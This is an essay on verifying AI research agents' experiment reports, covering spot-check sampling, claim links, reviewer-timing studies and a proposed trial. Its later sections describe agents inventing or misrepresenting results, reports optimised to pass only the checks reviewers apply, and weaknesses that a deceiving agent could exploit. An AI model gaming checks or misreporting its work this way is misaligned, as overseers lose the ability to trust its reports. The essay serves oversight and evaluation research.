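A reviewer's chance of catching an error by checking random claims depends less on the length of the report than on the share of its claims that are wrong. If a report has 120 claims and ten of them are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten claims at random has a 60% chance of finding at least one error.

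The calculation fails if the agent chooses the sample. An agent that knows which five claims are wrong can offer ten of the other 55, and the chance of finding an error falls to zero. An honest agent can also bias the sample by choosing claims with tidy evidence. The reviewer or the harness should draw the sample after the agent submits the final report, because an agent that knows the sample in advance can take extra care with those claims. Nobody should draw a new sample because the first one contained an error.

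The agent shouldn't control the list of claims either. If it adds 140 trivial true claims to the 60, ten random checks find at least one of the five errors only 23% of the time. A sentence without a claim record would never be drawn, which is another reason to have a separate program extract the claims from the finished text. The reviewer should then set aside trivial claims before drawing the sample.

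A random sample suits a reviewer who wants to estimate the report's error rate or compare agents. When a decision rests on a few claims, the reviewer should check all of those and choose the remaining checks at random. Suppose the conclusion depends on eight of the 60 claims, and one of the eight is wrong. Twenty random checks would include it only a third of the time, while checking all eight and 12 of the others always includes it. However, this checks fewer of the other claims. If all five errors are instead among those 52 claims, the chance of finding at least one drops from 88% to 75%. The reviewer also can't treat the share of errors in this combined sample as the error rate of the whole report.

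### When to audit or reject

*Clarus* (2026), a design for networks of research agents, varies the depth of an audit with the risk. It reserves independent or human review for certain cases, such as results that affect later experiments, because audits take time and can reach the wrong verdict. A team can set its own triggers for closer review before it reads any reports.

| What the reviewer finds | Response |
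|---|---|
| The package does not start, or a main claim has no evidence attached | Return the report before spending time on it |
| Recomputation refutes a number | Have the agent correct it, and recheck every claim that depends on it |
| A random check finds a substantive error, the report omits a deviation, or a score is implausibly high | Carry out a full audit |
| The agent invented data or runs, or altered the scoring | Reject the report and audit the agent's earlier work |
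| A main claim still has no evidence after a request | Reject that claim |

In a full audit, the reviewer checks every claim, reads the relevant logs and has somebody retrain the model behind the main result. One error among ten randomly chosen claims is enough to justify a full audit, because it suggests about six errors in a report with 60 claims, though the estimate is rough.

In variant B's report, the reviewer can accept the baseline's mean and have the agent correct B's mean to 72.8. Because the agent reported a best seed's score as an average, a program should also recompute every other average in the report. The claim that B is more accurate stays provisional until the final test. That test is probably worth its 56 GPU-hours, since adopting B would affect every later comparison.

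## How much human time the structure saves

The timings in the 30-minute review assume that links and claim records make checking faster. Two experiments timed readers to test a similar assumption, but they used short AI-written summaries of basketball games and medical notes rather than experiment reports, and they showed the evidence on the same screen as the text. The evidence about variant B is spread over the outputs of 12 variants, so links might save a reviewer of variant B more time than they saved these readers, though nobody has measured this.

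### Two timed experiments

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes SymGen, a method in which a language model writes a reference to a field in a data file instead of typing the number, and software fills in the value. When a reader points at a number, a label shows which field it came from and the matching table cell lights up.

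The researchers took five game summaries by GPT-4, checked them by hand and made three faulty versions of each. In each faulty version, they swapped one reference for another whose value was within two units of the original. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points when he had scored 37. Pointing at the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. The planted errors are therefore misattributed numbers, like the 74.6 in the report on variant B.

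Sixty people recruited online each judged four summaries, two with links and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. The timer started when the page opened and stopped when the participant answered "consistent" or "inconsistent". Participants earned a reward for correct answers.

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested links between AI-written summaries and the medical notes they summarise. Pointing at a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage in the note. The analysis covers 20 people, most recruited from a patient and family advisory council. Each answered eight questions, half with links. An answer counted as correct only if the reader ticked exactly the right options out of five, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing.

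Four of the questions used summaries containing real GPT-4 mistakes, and the reader had to notice that the summary disagreed with the note. The other four used summaries that doctors had verified.

| Experiment | Measure | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Minutes per summary | 2.50 | 1.98 |
| | Errors found | Equally likely | Equally likely |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues, faulty summaries | Minutes per question | 2.9 | 1.8 |
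| | Correct answers | 12.5% | 70% |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues, verified summaries | Correct answers | 75% | 90% |

SymGen's links saved people 31 seconds per summary, or 21%, but didn't help them find more errors. This is surprising because pointing at a faulty number would have shown them where it came from. Participants were also slightly more confident with links (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44), but no more accurate.

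The "equally likely" result is weak evidence that the links had no effect on error detection, because each condition had only about 60 faulty summaries by design. If people find between 50% and 80% of errors, the margin of error on the difference is 14 to 18 percentage points. The links could have raised or lowered detection by ten points without the study showing it.

The medical readers gained much more. With links, they answered 28 of 40 questions correctly on the faulty summaries, compared with 5 of 40 without, and they took 38% less time. The improvement on verified summaries could be due to chance. The questions about faulty summaries were deliberately tricky, so readers without links would probably get more than 5 of 40 right on ordinary questions.

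The two results may differ because people had different tasks. SymGen's participants were told to look for a contradiction, so they did that with or without links. The medical readers had a question to answer, and the summary seemed to answer it, so without a link to the contradicting passage they might not have looked for it. A reviewer deciding whether to adopt variant B is in a similar position, because the report already offers an answer.

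The medical readers' confidence didn't differ significantly between conditions, even though readers in one condition were right one time in eight and readers in another were right 70% of the time. A reviewer's feeling that they checked a report properly is therefore poor evidence that they did.

### The time it takes to make good links

Links can take up human time before they save any. In the medical study, GPT-4 added the links after writing the summaries. Doctors checked 159 links and found that 129 were completely correct, 18 slightly changed the meaning and 12 were wrong. Validating one summary of about 150 words against a note of about 300 words took an expert 10 to 25 minutes.

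Links saved readers about 1.1 minutes per question, so readers would have to answer between 9 and 23 questions before the links saved as much time as one validation took. Validating the links may be worthwhile for a document with many readers. But an experiment report may have only one reader, and a person who validates every link for that reader has already done most of the review.

SymGen avoids most of this work because the model creates each reference as it writes. When three of the researchers judged the references in 20 summaries, more than 99% were correct. Searching the data afterwards for each number in the text produced the right link less than half the time. This supports having agents link their claims as they write, although the summaries were based on basketball tables, which are much tidier than an agent's working folder.

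Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link can make a reader overestimate how well the source supports a claim. They also suspect that good links may discourage people from reading the whole source. Both effects would make a review faster.

### Less to read

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a system that looks for a small part of a document from which a language model gives the same answer as it gave from the whole. BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and finds a set of blocks that reproduces the answer. It then removes sentences until removing any one more would change the answer. For scientific papers averaging about 9,000 tokens, roughly 300 tokens remained.

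The paper reports that "human review effort" falls to between 3% and 12% on five collections of documents. These percentages are the share of the text that a person would have to read, not the time it would take. Reading 3% of a paper may take much more than 3% of the time needed to read it all, because the reader has to work out what the isolated sentences mean.

Eight people also tried the system on police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated BLIP's extracts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages found by an ordinary similarity search. They judged that BLIP's extracts contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with 21% for the search. The study doesn't report how long people took, and an extract that seems useful may still lead to a wrong verdict.

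People without a useful extract typically tried about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches to find the relevant passage. A reviewer searching an agent's folder for the number 74.6 has to do the same work, and links could remove most of it. In the police-records project that motivated BLIP, an engineer's custom keyword search reportedly cut review time to a seventh, but it also missed relevant passages and returned irrelevant ones.

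An extract that reproduces a model's answer can reproduce a wrong one, because the model may make the same mistake twice. If a model mistook the score for seed 3 for variant B's mean, BLIP could return only the line for seed 3, without the other four scores that a reader needs to correct the mean.

### When people see the evidence but don't act on it

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that resembles a set of claim records. The interface splits an AI's answer into claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and points out relevant claims the answer left out. The comparison interface had ordinary citations that opened the quoted passage.

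The participants were 26 people in research roles at NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with each interface, with a suggested time of 20 minutes per text. The researchers preregistered the study.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
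| Confidence in the finished work, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, while those in similarity and confidence were not. People trusted the AI less after seeing how its claims matched the evidence, but they didn't change its text any more than before.

Over half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and several complained that the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another found the interface cluttered on a small laptop screen. The result may therefore reflect a slow, unfamiliar tool more than claim records in general. It is still relevant to experiment reports, because their reviewers are also short of time.

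The amount of editing is a rough measure of checking. Someone could verify every sentence and find nothing to change, or correct the one number that matters and barely change the similarity score. Doubt alone didn't lead to more rewriting in the study, but the study had no planted errors, so it can't show whether PaperTrail helped people find mistakes.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished the study. The reasons included finishing each task in under ten minutes without using the interface, entering gibberish, and being held up by slow responses. These exclusions make sense for measuring how the interface affects people who use it, but they make the sample less suitable for estimating what happens in practice, where some reviewers will also finish quickly without opening anything.

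### Savings that people estimate

Self-estimated savings are easy to collect and often larger than measured ones. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had tried CoSLR, a system that helps researchers conduct literature reviews. The system requires a person's approval at several points before it continues. After about 15 minutes' use, participants estimated how much time it saved compared with a traditional review:

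- 23.8% estimated less than 25%
- 49.2% estimated between 25% and 50%
- 27.0% estimated more than 50%

Nobody timed a review with or without the system. A systematic review normally takes far longer than 15 minutes, so participants were comparing a short trial with their idea of the full job. Their estimates also cover searching, summarising and writing, while only checking time is relevant to an experiment report. These estimates shouldn't be averaged with the 21% from SymGen or treated as support for it.

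The survey is more useful as a warning that people may approve reports without checking them. Of the 63 participants, 22 rated their trust in the system's summaries and reports without further human checking as high, 22 as neutral and 19 as low. People who expected larger time savings also tended to trust unchecked output more (correlation 0.30), so some of the saving they imagined may have come from skipping the check. These are survey answers, so they don't show how many people would approve a report without reading it.

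Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, interviewed eight researchers who use AI for research writing. One described copying paper titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to check whether the papers were real. Another valued a tool that linked its text to the exact place in a paper. Links would shorten such searches, but the study didn't measure by how much.

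### Why speed alone is a bad measure

A reviewer can save time by finding the evidence faster or by no longer looking for it, and review time alone doesn't show which one happened.

A study could record a large time saving while the reviews got worse, if enough reviewers trust a number because it has a link. Suppose the report on variant B gives a false result, 74.6, and links it to the score for seed 3. One reviewer opens the link and rejects the number. Another sees the link, assumes somebody has checked it, and moves on, finishing sooner but approving the false result.

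A measure that combines speed and accuracy has to count missed errors and false alarms separately and assign a penalty to each. Dividing correct verdicts by minutes isn't enough. Half of SymGen's summaries were correct on average, so a participant who answered "consistent" every time without reading would have been right about half the time, and would have given more correct verdicts per minute than any careful reader could.

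One way to do this is to estimate the total time that a review costs the team:

total = T + p × m × C + (1 − p) × f × F

Here T is the review time, p is the share of reports with a serious error, m is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, and C is the time lost to each missed error. The variable f is the share of sound reports that the reviewer wrongly questions, and F is the time lost to each wrongly questioned report.

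The following numbers are invented. They are based on the assumptions that 30% of reports contain one serious error, that a missed error wastes ten hours of later work, and that a false alarm wastes half an hour.

| | Opens the links | Skims |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Serious errors missed | 20% | 80% |
| Sound reports wrongly questioned | 10% | 2% |
| Average cost of missed errors | 36 minutes | 144 minutes |
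| Average cost of false alarms | 2 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Total per report | 58 minutes | 149 minutes |

The skimming reviewer saves 15 minutes on each report but loses the team about an hour and a half. Skimming would be better only if a missed error wasted less than about 93 minutes. That might be true of a quick exploratory result that nobody plans to build on, but probably not of a new baseline.

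### A trial for experiment reports

A trial could settle how much time the structure saves by comparing two versions of the same reports. The ordinary version would have the text, tables, code and logs as the agent left them. The structured version would add the first page, deviation table, claim records and links. Both versions would need to contain the same evidence. If only the structured version included the scores for each seed, the trial would measure the value of having the scores, not of presenting them well.

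The reports should come from real agent projects. Experts would first audit them and correct any errors they found, because a reviewer who flagged an error the experts had missed would be wrongly counted as raising a false alarm. The researchers would then randomly choose half of the reports and plant three errors in each.

The choice of errors could easily decide the trial's result. If the first page labels every planted error "Refuted", the trial tests only whether people can read a label. Each faulty report should therefore contain one error that the software catches, one that it leaves unchecked and one that it wrongly approves. A faulty version of the variant B report could have these three errors.

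| Planted error | What the structured version displays | What a reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The text claims five seeds for all 12 variants, but one had four | Refuted, with the run count | Read the status |
| B trained for longer than the baseline, but the text says that training was equal | Not checked, with links to both configurations | Open the links and compare |
| The text gives B's mean as 74.6 | Confirmed, with a link to seed 3 | Doubt the status and open the link |

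The last error matters most for safety, because the structure could make reviewers worse at finding it. They may trust the 74.6 because of its label, which the ordinary version doesn't have.

Reviewers should be people who run machine-learning experiments themselves. Each would review four reports on different projects, two in each version. A computer would randomly assign the reports, versions and order, with every report appearing equally often in both versions. Because PaperTrail's users struggled with an unfamiliar interface, reviewers should practise on two other reports first.

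Reviewers could spend up to 30 minutes on each report. They would list the claims they reject, give the evidence against each and decide whether to accept the report. A planted error would count as found only if the reviewer identified the claim and gave a valid reason, whereas SymGen's experiment counted a lucky guess of "inconsistent" as a success. Two people would score the answers without knowing which version the reviewer saw.

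The trial would record four main outcomes:

- **Time:** minutes from opening the report to submitting the verdict.
- **Detection rate:** the share of planted errors found, overall and for each of the three types.
- **False alarms:** the share of sound reports in which the reviewer rejects a correct claim.
- **Evidence opened:** which links or files the reviewer looked at before giving a verdict.

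Review time has to be interpreted together with the number of errors found, because some reviewers will use the full 30 minutes with either version. A better layout can't reduce their time, but it may let them find more errors.

Reviewers should be paid for the errors they find and lose some pay for false alarms. Otherwise, they could do well by rejecting everything. They should have the same AI assistant for both versions, since many would use one at work. The analysis should include everyone the computer assigned, even those who finish in three minutes without opening a link. The log of opened evidence would show how many reviewers do this.

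Review time is much easier to measure than error detection. The next table gives the rough sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of a clear answer. These sizes are based on the assumptions that reviewers find half of the errors in ordinary reports, that the standard deviation of review times is 45% of the mean, and that a reviewer who finds one error in a report is somewhat more likely to find the others.

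| Question | Needed for each version | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the structure cut review time by 20%? | 80 reviews | 40 |
| Does it raise detection from 50% to 65%? | 234 planted errors | 78 |
| Can we rule out a fall in detection of more than 10 points? | 433 planted errors | 144 |

A study with 40 reviewers could therefore show a convincing time saving but provide very little evidence on whether people were missing more errors. The full trial would take up to 288 hours of reviewing, plus practice. Getting a precise answer for each type of error would require still more reviewers.

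The researchers should preregister what counts as success. A reasonable rule would require that review time falls by at least 20%, the data rule out a ten-point fall in detection, and false alarms don't rise by more than an agreed amount. Suppose review time falls and reviewers find more of the errors marked "Refuted" but fewer of those marked "Confirmed". The links may still be useful, but the status labels would need to change, perhaps to state what the software compared. If reviewers find more errors but take just as long, a team might still adopt the structure for important results.

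A team without 144 reviewers can still test its own reviews on a smaller scale. With the reviewers' agreement, it can occasionally plant an error in a report, record whether the reviewer finds it and how long the review takes, and remove the error before anyone uses the result. After 40 planted errors, the team would know its detection rate to within about 15 percentage points. If it randomly chooses an ordinary or structured format for each report, it can also start to see whether faster reviews miss more errors.

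## Errors that survive a well-structured report

A team can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and other kinds can survive every check described so far. Suppose the agent corrects variant B's mean to 72.8%. The number now matches the five scores, its claim record leads to the right runs, and the package reproduces it. The number could still mislead the team for any of these reasons.

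| Cause | How it could affect variant B | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed experiment, recorded faithfully | B trained on some of the test items | Test the experiment itself, for example by searching for overlapping data |
| A conclusion wider than its evidence | "B is the better method", from one dataset | Try the claim under a neighbouring condition |
| Missing alternatives | The agent dropped a better variant after a weak trial | Record how strong a test each alternative received |
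| Errors shared by the agent and its AI checker | Both assume that a data file is clean | Combine checkers that work in different ways |
| A report optimised to pass the checks | The main numbers are right and the others are not | Use checks that the agent can't predict |

### A flawed experiment, recorded faithfully

Suppose somebody made a reordered copy of the dataset before setting the test items aside, and B's code loads its training examples from that copy. As a result, 15% of the test items are also in B's training data. The baseline uses the correct file. The run record lists both files with their hashes, and all its entries are correct.

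B scores 85% on the test items it has already seen. If x is its accuracy on the rest, then

0.15 × 85 + 0.85 × x = 72.8

which gives x = 70.6. On items it hasn't seen, B is therefore 0.6 points below the baseline's 71.2%, assuming that the baseline does equally well on both parts of the test set. A gap of 0.6 points is only about one standard error, so it doesn't show that B is worse, but nothing remains of the 1.6-point lead.

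The assumption about the baseline matters. If the leaked items are easy and the baseline scores more than 74.3% on them, it must score below 70.6% on the others, and B would still be ahead there. The team can check this in about ten minutes by scoring the saved models of both methods on the clean 85% of the test set. It should then retrain B without the leaked items, since the extra training data may also have helped B on the clean items.

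More seeds would not reveal the problem, because every new run of B would load the same file. They would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but leave the effect of the leak unchanged. If 72.8% is B's true average on the contaminated test set, the planned final test with 14 new seeds per method would confirm B's lead more than nine times in ten.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that a number certified by their checker matches a recorded result, but that the experiment behind the result may be unsound. The audit by Shen and colleagues showed that leaks are also fairly common in agents' work.

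A program can look for a leak by comparing the hashes of all training items with those of all test items. This finds exact copies but misses resized images and reworded sentences, so finding those requires a search for near-duplicates. A more general test is to shuffle the labels of the whole dataset before making any of the training files. The labels then contain nothing to learn, so a method that scores clearly above chance on the test set must have had access to the test labels. This test requires an extra training run, but it can expose a leak that nobody thought to look for.

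### Conclusions wider than their evidence

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent from Edison Scientific that analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement links to the code or paper behind it. Expert scientists judged 102 statements from three of these reports by repeating the analysis or searching the literature themselves, without seeing the linked sources. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

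| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis, which interprets results | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Only 19 of the statements were synthesis statements, so the true accuracy for that type could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The company also chose the reports, which it calls representative. Even so, the gap in accuracy between synthesis and the other types is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and their evaluators found that its claims were often too strong.

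A link can't prevent this kind of error, because the linked analysis can be real and correct but still not justify the sentence. Reviewers should probably spend their time on synthesis, which made up 19% of the statements but contained 8 of the 21 errors.

An agent can also reach a correct result and explain it wrongly. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents whether the arrival times of light in a simulated particle detector could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent's result held up on its own data, but the agent either gave an explanation that contradicted those data or claimed more than it had tested.

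Muons produce a sharper initial burst of light than electrons, with 37% of their light arriving within the first nanosecond, compared with 17% for electrons. Three agents concluded the opposite because they measured how much of an event's light arrived in the first fifth or quarter of that event's duration. At a distance of 10 metres, this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. Electron events contain far more light, and a few late arrivals stretch their duration, which makes the first quarter longer. At 25 metres, the agents' measure gave 51% for both particles.

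The numbers in such a report would pass a provenance check. Eulig's countermeasure is to test the agent's claim, as stated, under one neighbouring condition, such as another distance. This flagged the overgeneralised claims in the study. Recomputing the right quantity flagged the rest, but someone must already know what that quantity is. The evidence comes from a single simulation, and Eulig tried the checks on the same attempts that had revealed the problem.

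For variant B, the neighbouring condition would be a second dataset, named in the plan. If B's lead disappears on that dataset, the result still holds, but only for the first one.

An agent's good judgement at one point in a project isn't evidence that it will judge well at the next. Eulig gave five other agents a false statement about the particles as background, and all five rejected it after seeing their data. One of them then defended its chosen measure by claiming a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own results gave 6.7 nanoseconds.

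### Alternatives that never had a fair trial

A history of dead ends may include a good idea that an agent abandoned after a poor test. Another five of Eulig's agents had to follow a set procedure that included challenging their own conclusions. All five computed the share of early light, which distinguishes the particles best in a window of 0.5 to 2 nanoseconds. Four used windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, found only a weak difference and dropped the idea. The entry "Tested early light; weak separation" would be accurate, but it would steer later readers away from the right answer.

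The same problem occurred on a larger scale in both projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model calls, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers whose unpublished papers supplied the questions then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with rented processors and supplied code to reproduce every result. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

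One agent studied how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Within 14 hours it rejected all six approaches it had considered, mostly using artificial shifts in the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, although 110 hours remained before the original deadline. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who had worked on the question, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours and a few positive results. It never tried the other methods on its list.

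A reviewer could have traced and reproduced the numbers in both papers and still learned little about the original questions. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and their graders may have been harsher than ordinary referees because they had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software had many of the same failings, though that agent found and used real data that had shifted.

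Two additions to the report would help reviewers find missing alternatives. Somebody who knows the field can list rival methods and explanations in the plan, before the agent starts to favour one. The agent can also record how strongly it tested each rejected idea, including the range of settings it tried and the smallest effect it could reliably have detected, so that readers can tell whether a method failed or was barely tested. In the invented project, the agent should record a failed variant as "no gain detected" and add that five seeds would probably have missed a gain of one point.

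### When the agent and its checker share a blind spot

Two AI reviewers can agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't settle which, since it may repeat its mistake. *Into the Unknown*'s official GPT-6 Astra judge gave the same verdict all four times on 90% of the criteria, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that its verdicts are correct.

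Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, running on Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions using the same instructions, rubric and grading code as the official judge. The second judge passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge passed 6.

| | Official judge passed | Official judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Second judge passed | 5 | 7 |
| Second judge failed | 1 | 17 |

The judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Each judge gave nearly the same answers when it regraded a submission, so random variation doesn't explain why one passed twice as many as the other. Both ranked the agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight developers in the same order. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which could mean it favoured models from its own company, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

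Nobody knows which judge was closer to the truth, because no expert ruled on the 438 criteria on which they disagreed. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the model may not be the only reason for the gap. A report that cites an AI reviewer's verdict should name the model and the software it ran in. If two judges disagree about a claim that matters, a person should read the evidence instead of taking a vote among judges.

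A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If both miss the same errors, 20% still get through, but people are more confident in the report because it was checked twice.

In the earlier comparison of the number checker with an AI verifier, the verifier accepted 11 of 35 unsupported numbers and the checker accepted 6. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to accept about two of the same numbers (35 × 11/35 × 6/35 = 1.9), and they shared one. The counts are small, but the two methods appear to complement each other, probably because the checker compares words by a fixed rule while the verifier interprets them.

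Two language models may be less independent as checkers because they can make the same errors. Three of Eulig's agents, all running on the same model, made the same error about early light without any contact with each other. In the leaked-data example, an AI reviewer may read the code and assume, as the agent did, that a file called "train_reordered" contains only training items, whereas a program that compares the items doesn't rely on the file's name. A team can measure how often checkers miss the same errors by planting errors and recording which ones each checker misses. It can then replace a checker that misses the same ones as another.

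### Reports optimised to pass the checks

An agent that knows how reviewers will check its report may improve the parts they check more than the rest. Claude Opus 5.5's submissions to *Into the Unknown* fit this pattern. The official judge rated their integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the number checker certified only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's.

The judge applied about 2.4 criteria per submission on whether numbers could be traced, mainly for headline values. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only 14% of these criteria, while the agents with no integrity passes failed between 39% and 58%. But Opus 5.5's eight checked papers contained 1,206 numbers, about 150 each, and the judge examined few of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly, but that many of its other numbers were no easier to trace than those of weaker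 agents.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis. The 14% is a lower bound, because the checker recognises only about a third of traceable numbers, and 99% of the agent's values occur somewhere in its files. Of the 14 uncertified numbers the researchers read, some were traceable but came from sentences crowded with other numbers, and others were values the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. To confirm the gap, people would need to label a larger sample of this agent's numbers. The study doesn't show that the agent was aiming at the judge's criteria, but a reviewer who checks only the headline numbers would miss the problem whether or not it was.

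Kirgis and colleagues required agents to have their drafts reviewed by a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, including hand-picked examples and conclusions based on too few tests. The agents usually added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same weak experiments. Each revision made the paper harder to fault for dishonesty but did little to answer the research question. The expert who reviewed one of the papers found it so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

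The agents could also consult outside AI review tools, and the most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports. A team should choose its review tools in advance and have the harness list every verdict, for the same reason it lists every variant.

The checks an agent uses to improve its report need to be separate from those used to decide whether to accept it. The agent can run the number checker and read an AI reviewer's comments any number of times. After it submits the final version, the harness can add a few unseen tests to the random spot check. If the agent does much worse on these than on the checks it could use beforehand, its earlier passes are weak evidence about the rest of the report. The team should replace the unseen tests occasionally, because an agent that receives detailed feedback on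 them can learn to pass them too.

An agent trying to deceive its reviewers could exploit any of these weaknesses, so teams should rely most on records and tests that the agent can't influence.

### Research without clear success criteria

The team can settle the doubt about variant B by testing it on clean data, but some research questions have no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan for automating alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Under this plan, AI agents do a growing share of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

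Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that people judge with systematic errors. One such task is judging an AI's safety from indirect measurements. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they might test its honesty in artificial situations and then judge how well the results apply to real ones. If people make the same mistake whenever they judge such work, an agent trained on their judgements will learn to make it too, and later reviewers will tend to miss it.

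Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to find in agents' work than in people's. Training an agent to win human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent tests whether a model will secretly pursue its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

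The second part of the argument is that even if each study is sound, a large number of studies that share an assumption can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. Agents built from the same model and trained on the same data are likely to share assumptions. The leak in variant B's training data is a small example of this problem, since all five seeds produce the same misleading result.

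Scientists usually correct such errors because later work that builds on them fails. If B is no better than the baseline, somebody will probably notice when it fails to beat the baseline on another dataset. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't depend on this, because people might first learn that a safety assessment was wrong when a dangerous system is already in use.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful, though it also treats evaluation as a serious obstacle. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a paper, from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI itself. In practice, most evaluation combines the two. If reviewers can't judge a paper directly, they can study how the AI behaves on tasks where they can judge the answer, and use that to predict how it will behave on the others.

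Carlsmith also separates three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. People judge "number-go-up" work mainly by whether a measurement improved. They judge "normal science" by whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes predictions that others can test. "Conceptual research" has no experiment or proof to settle a dispute, so people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Carlsmith argues that agents could do a great deal of that work first, including research into better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

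Both sides accept that some tasks are easier to check than others, but their disagreement depends largely on how well an agent's record on checkable tasks predicts its work on the rest. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as an open research problem, because nobody can confirm the prediction by grading the hard task. Eulig's results give some reason for caution, because a good record on well-specified experiments would have been a poor guide to the open question, at least in the simulation Eulig used. All five agents computed the right measure correctly and noted where it became unreliable when the prompt supplied it, but none found a measure that worked across the tested distances when the question was open.

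In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Anthropic's automated researchers, which were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, train small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattering agreement. They chose problems where success was measurable partly because of the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe, reasoning that they could use a benchmark to judge whether a method worked instead of relying on a fallible person.

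Their system had several of the safeguards described earlier. An agent wrote a short paper on its method before seeing any results, and the system froze that text. A second AI compared the paper with the code and rejected any important mismatch. A separate evaluator did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test items. Each behaviour also had one further benchmark that the agents didn't know about, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

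For all ten behaviours, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven behaviours for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the best methods also beat the best of their 30 ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. The hidden benchmark is better evidence because nobody used it to choose the best methods.

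This supports Carlsmith's optimism about research that people can measure, but it doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues. The benchmarks measure deception indirectly, and people had to decide that a lower deception score meant a less deceptive model. Using several benchmarks made that more plausible, because when the agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to the hidden benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested the methods in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and found improvements in almost every case. But if all these tests missed the same kind of deception, the agents' success would not reveal it.

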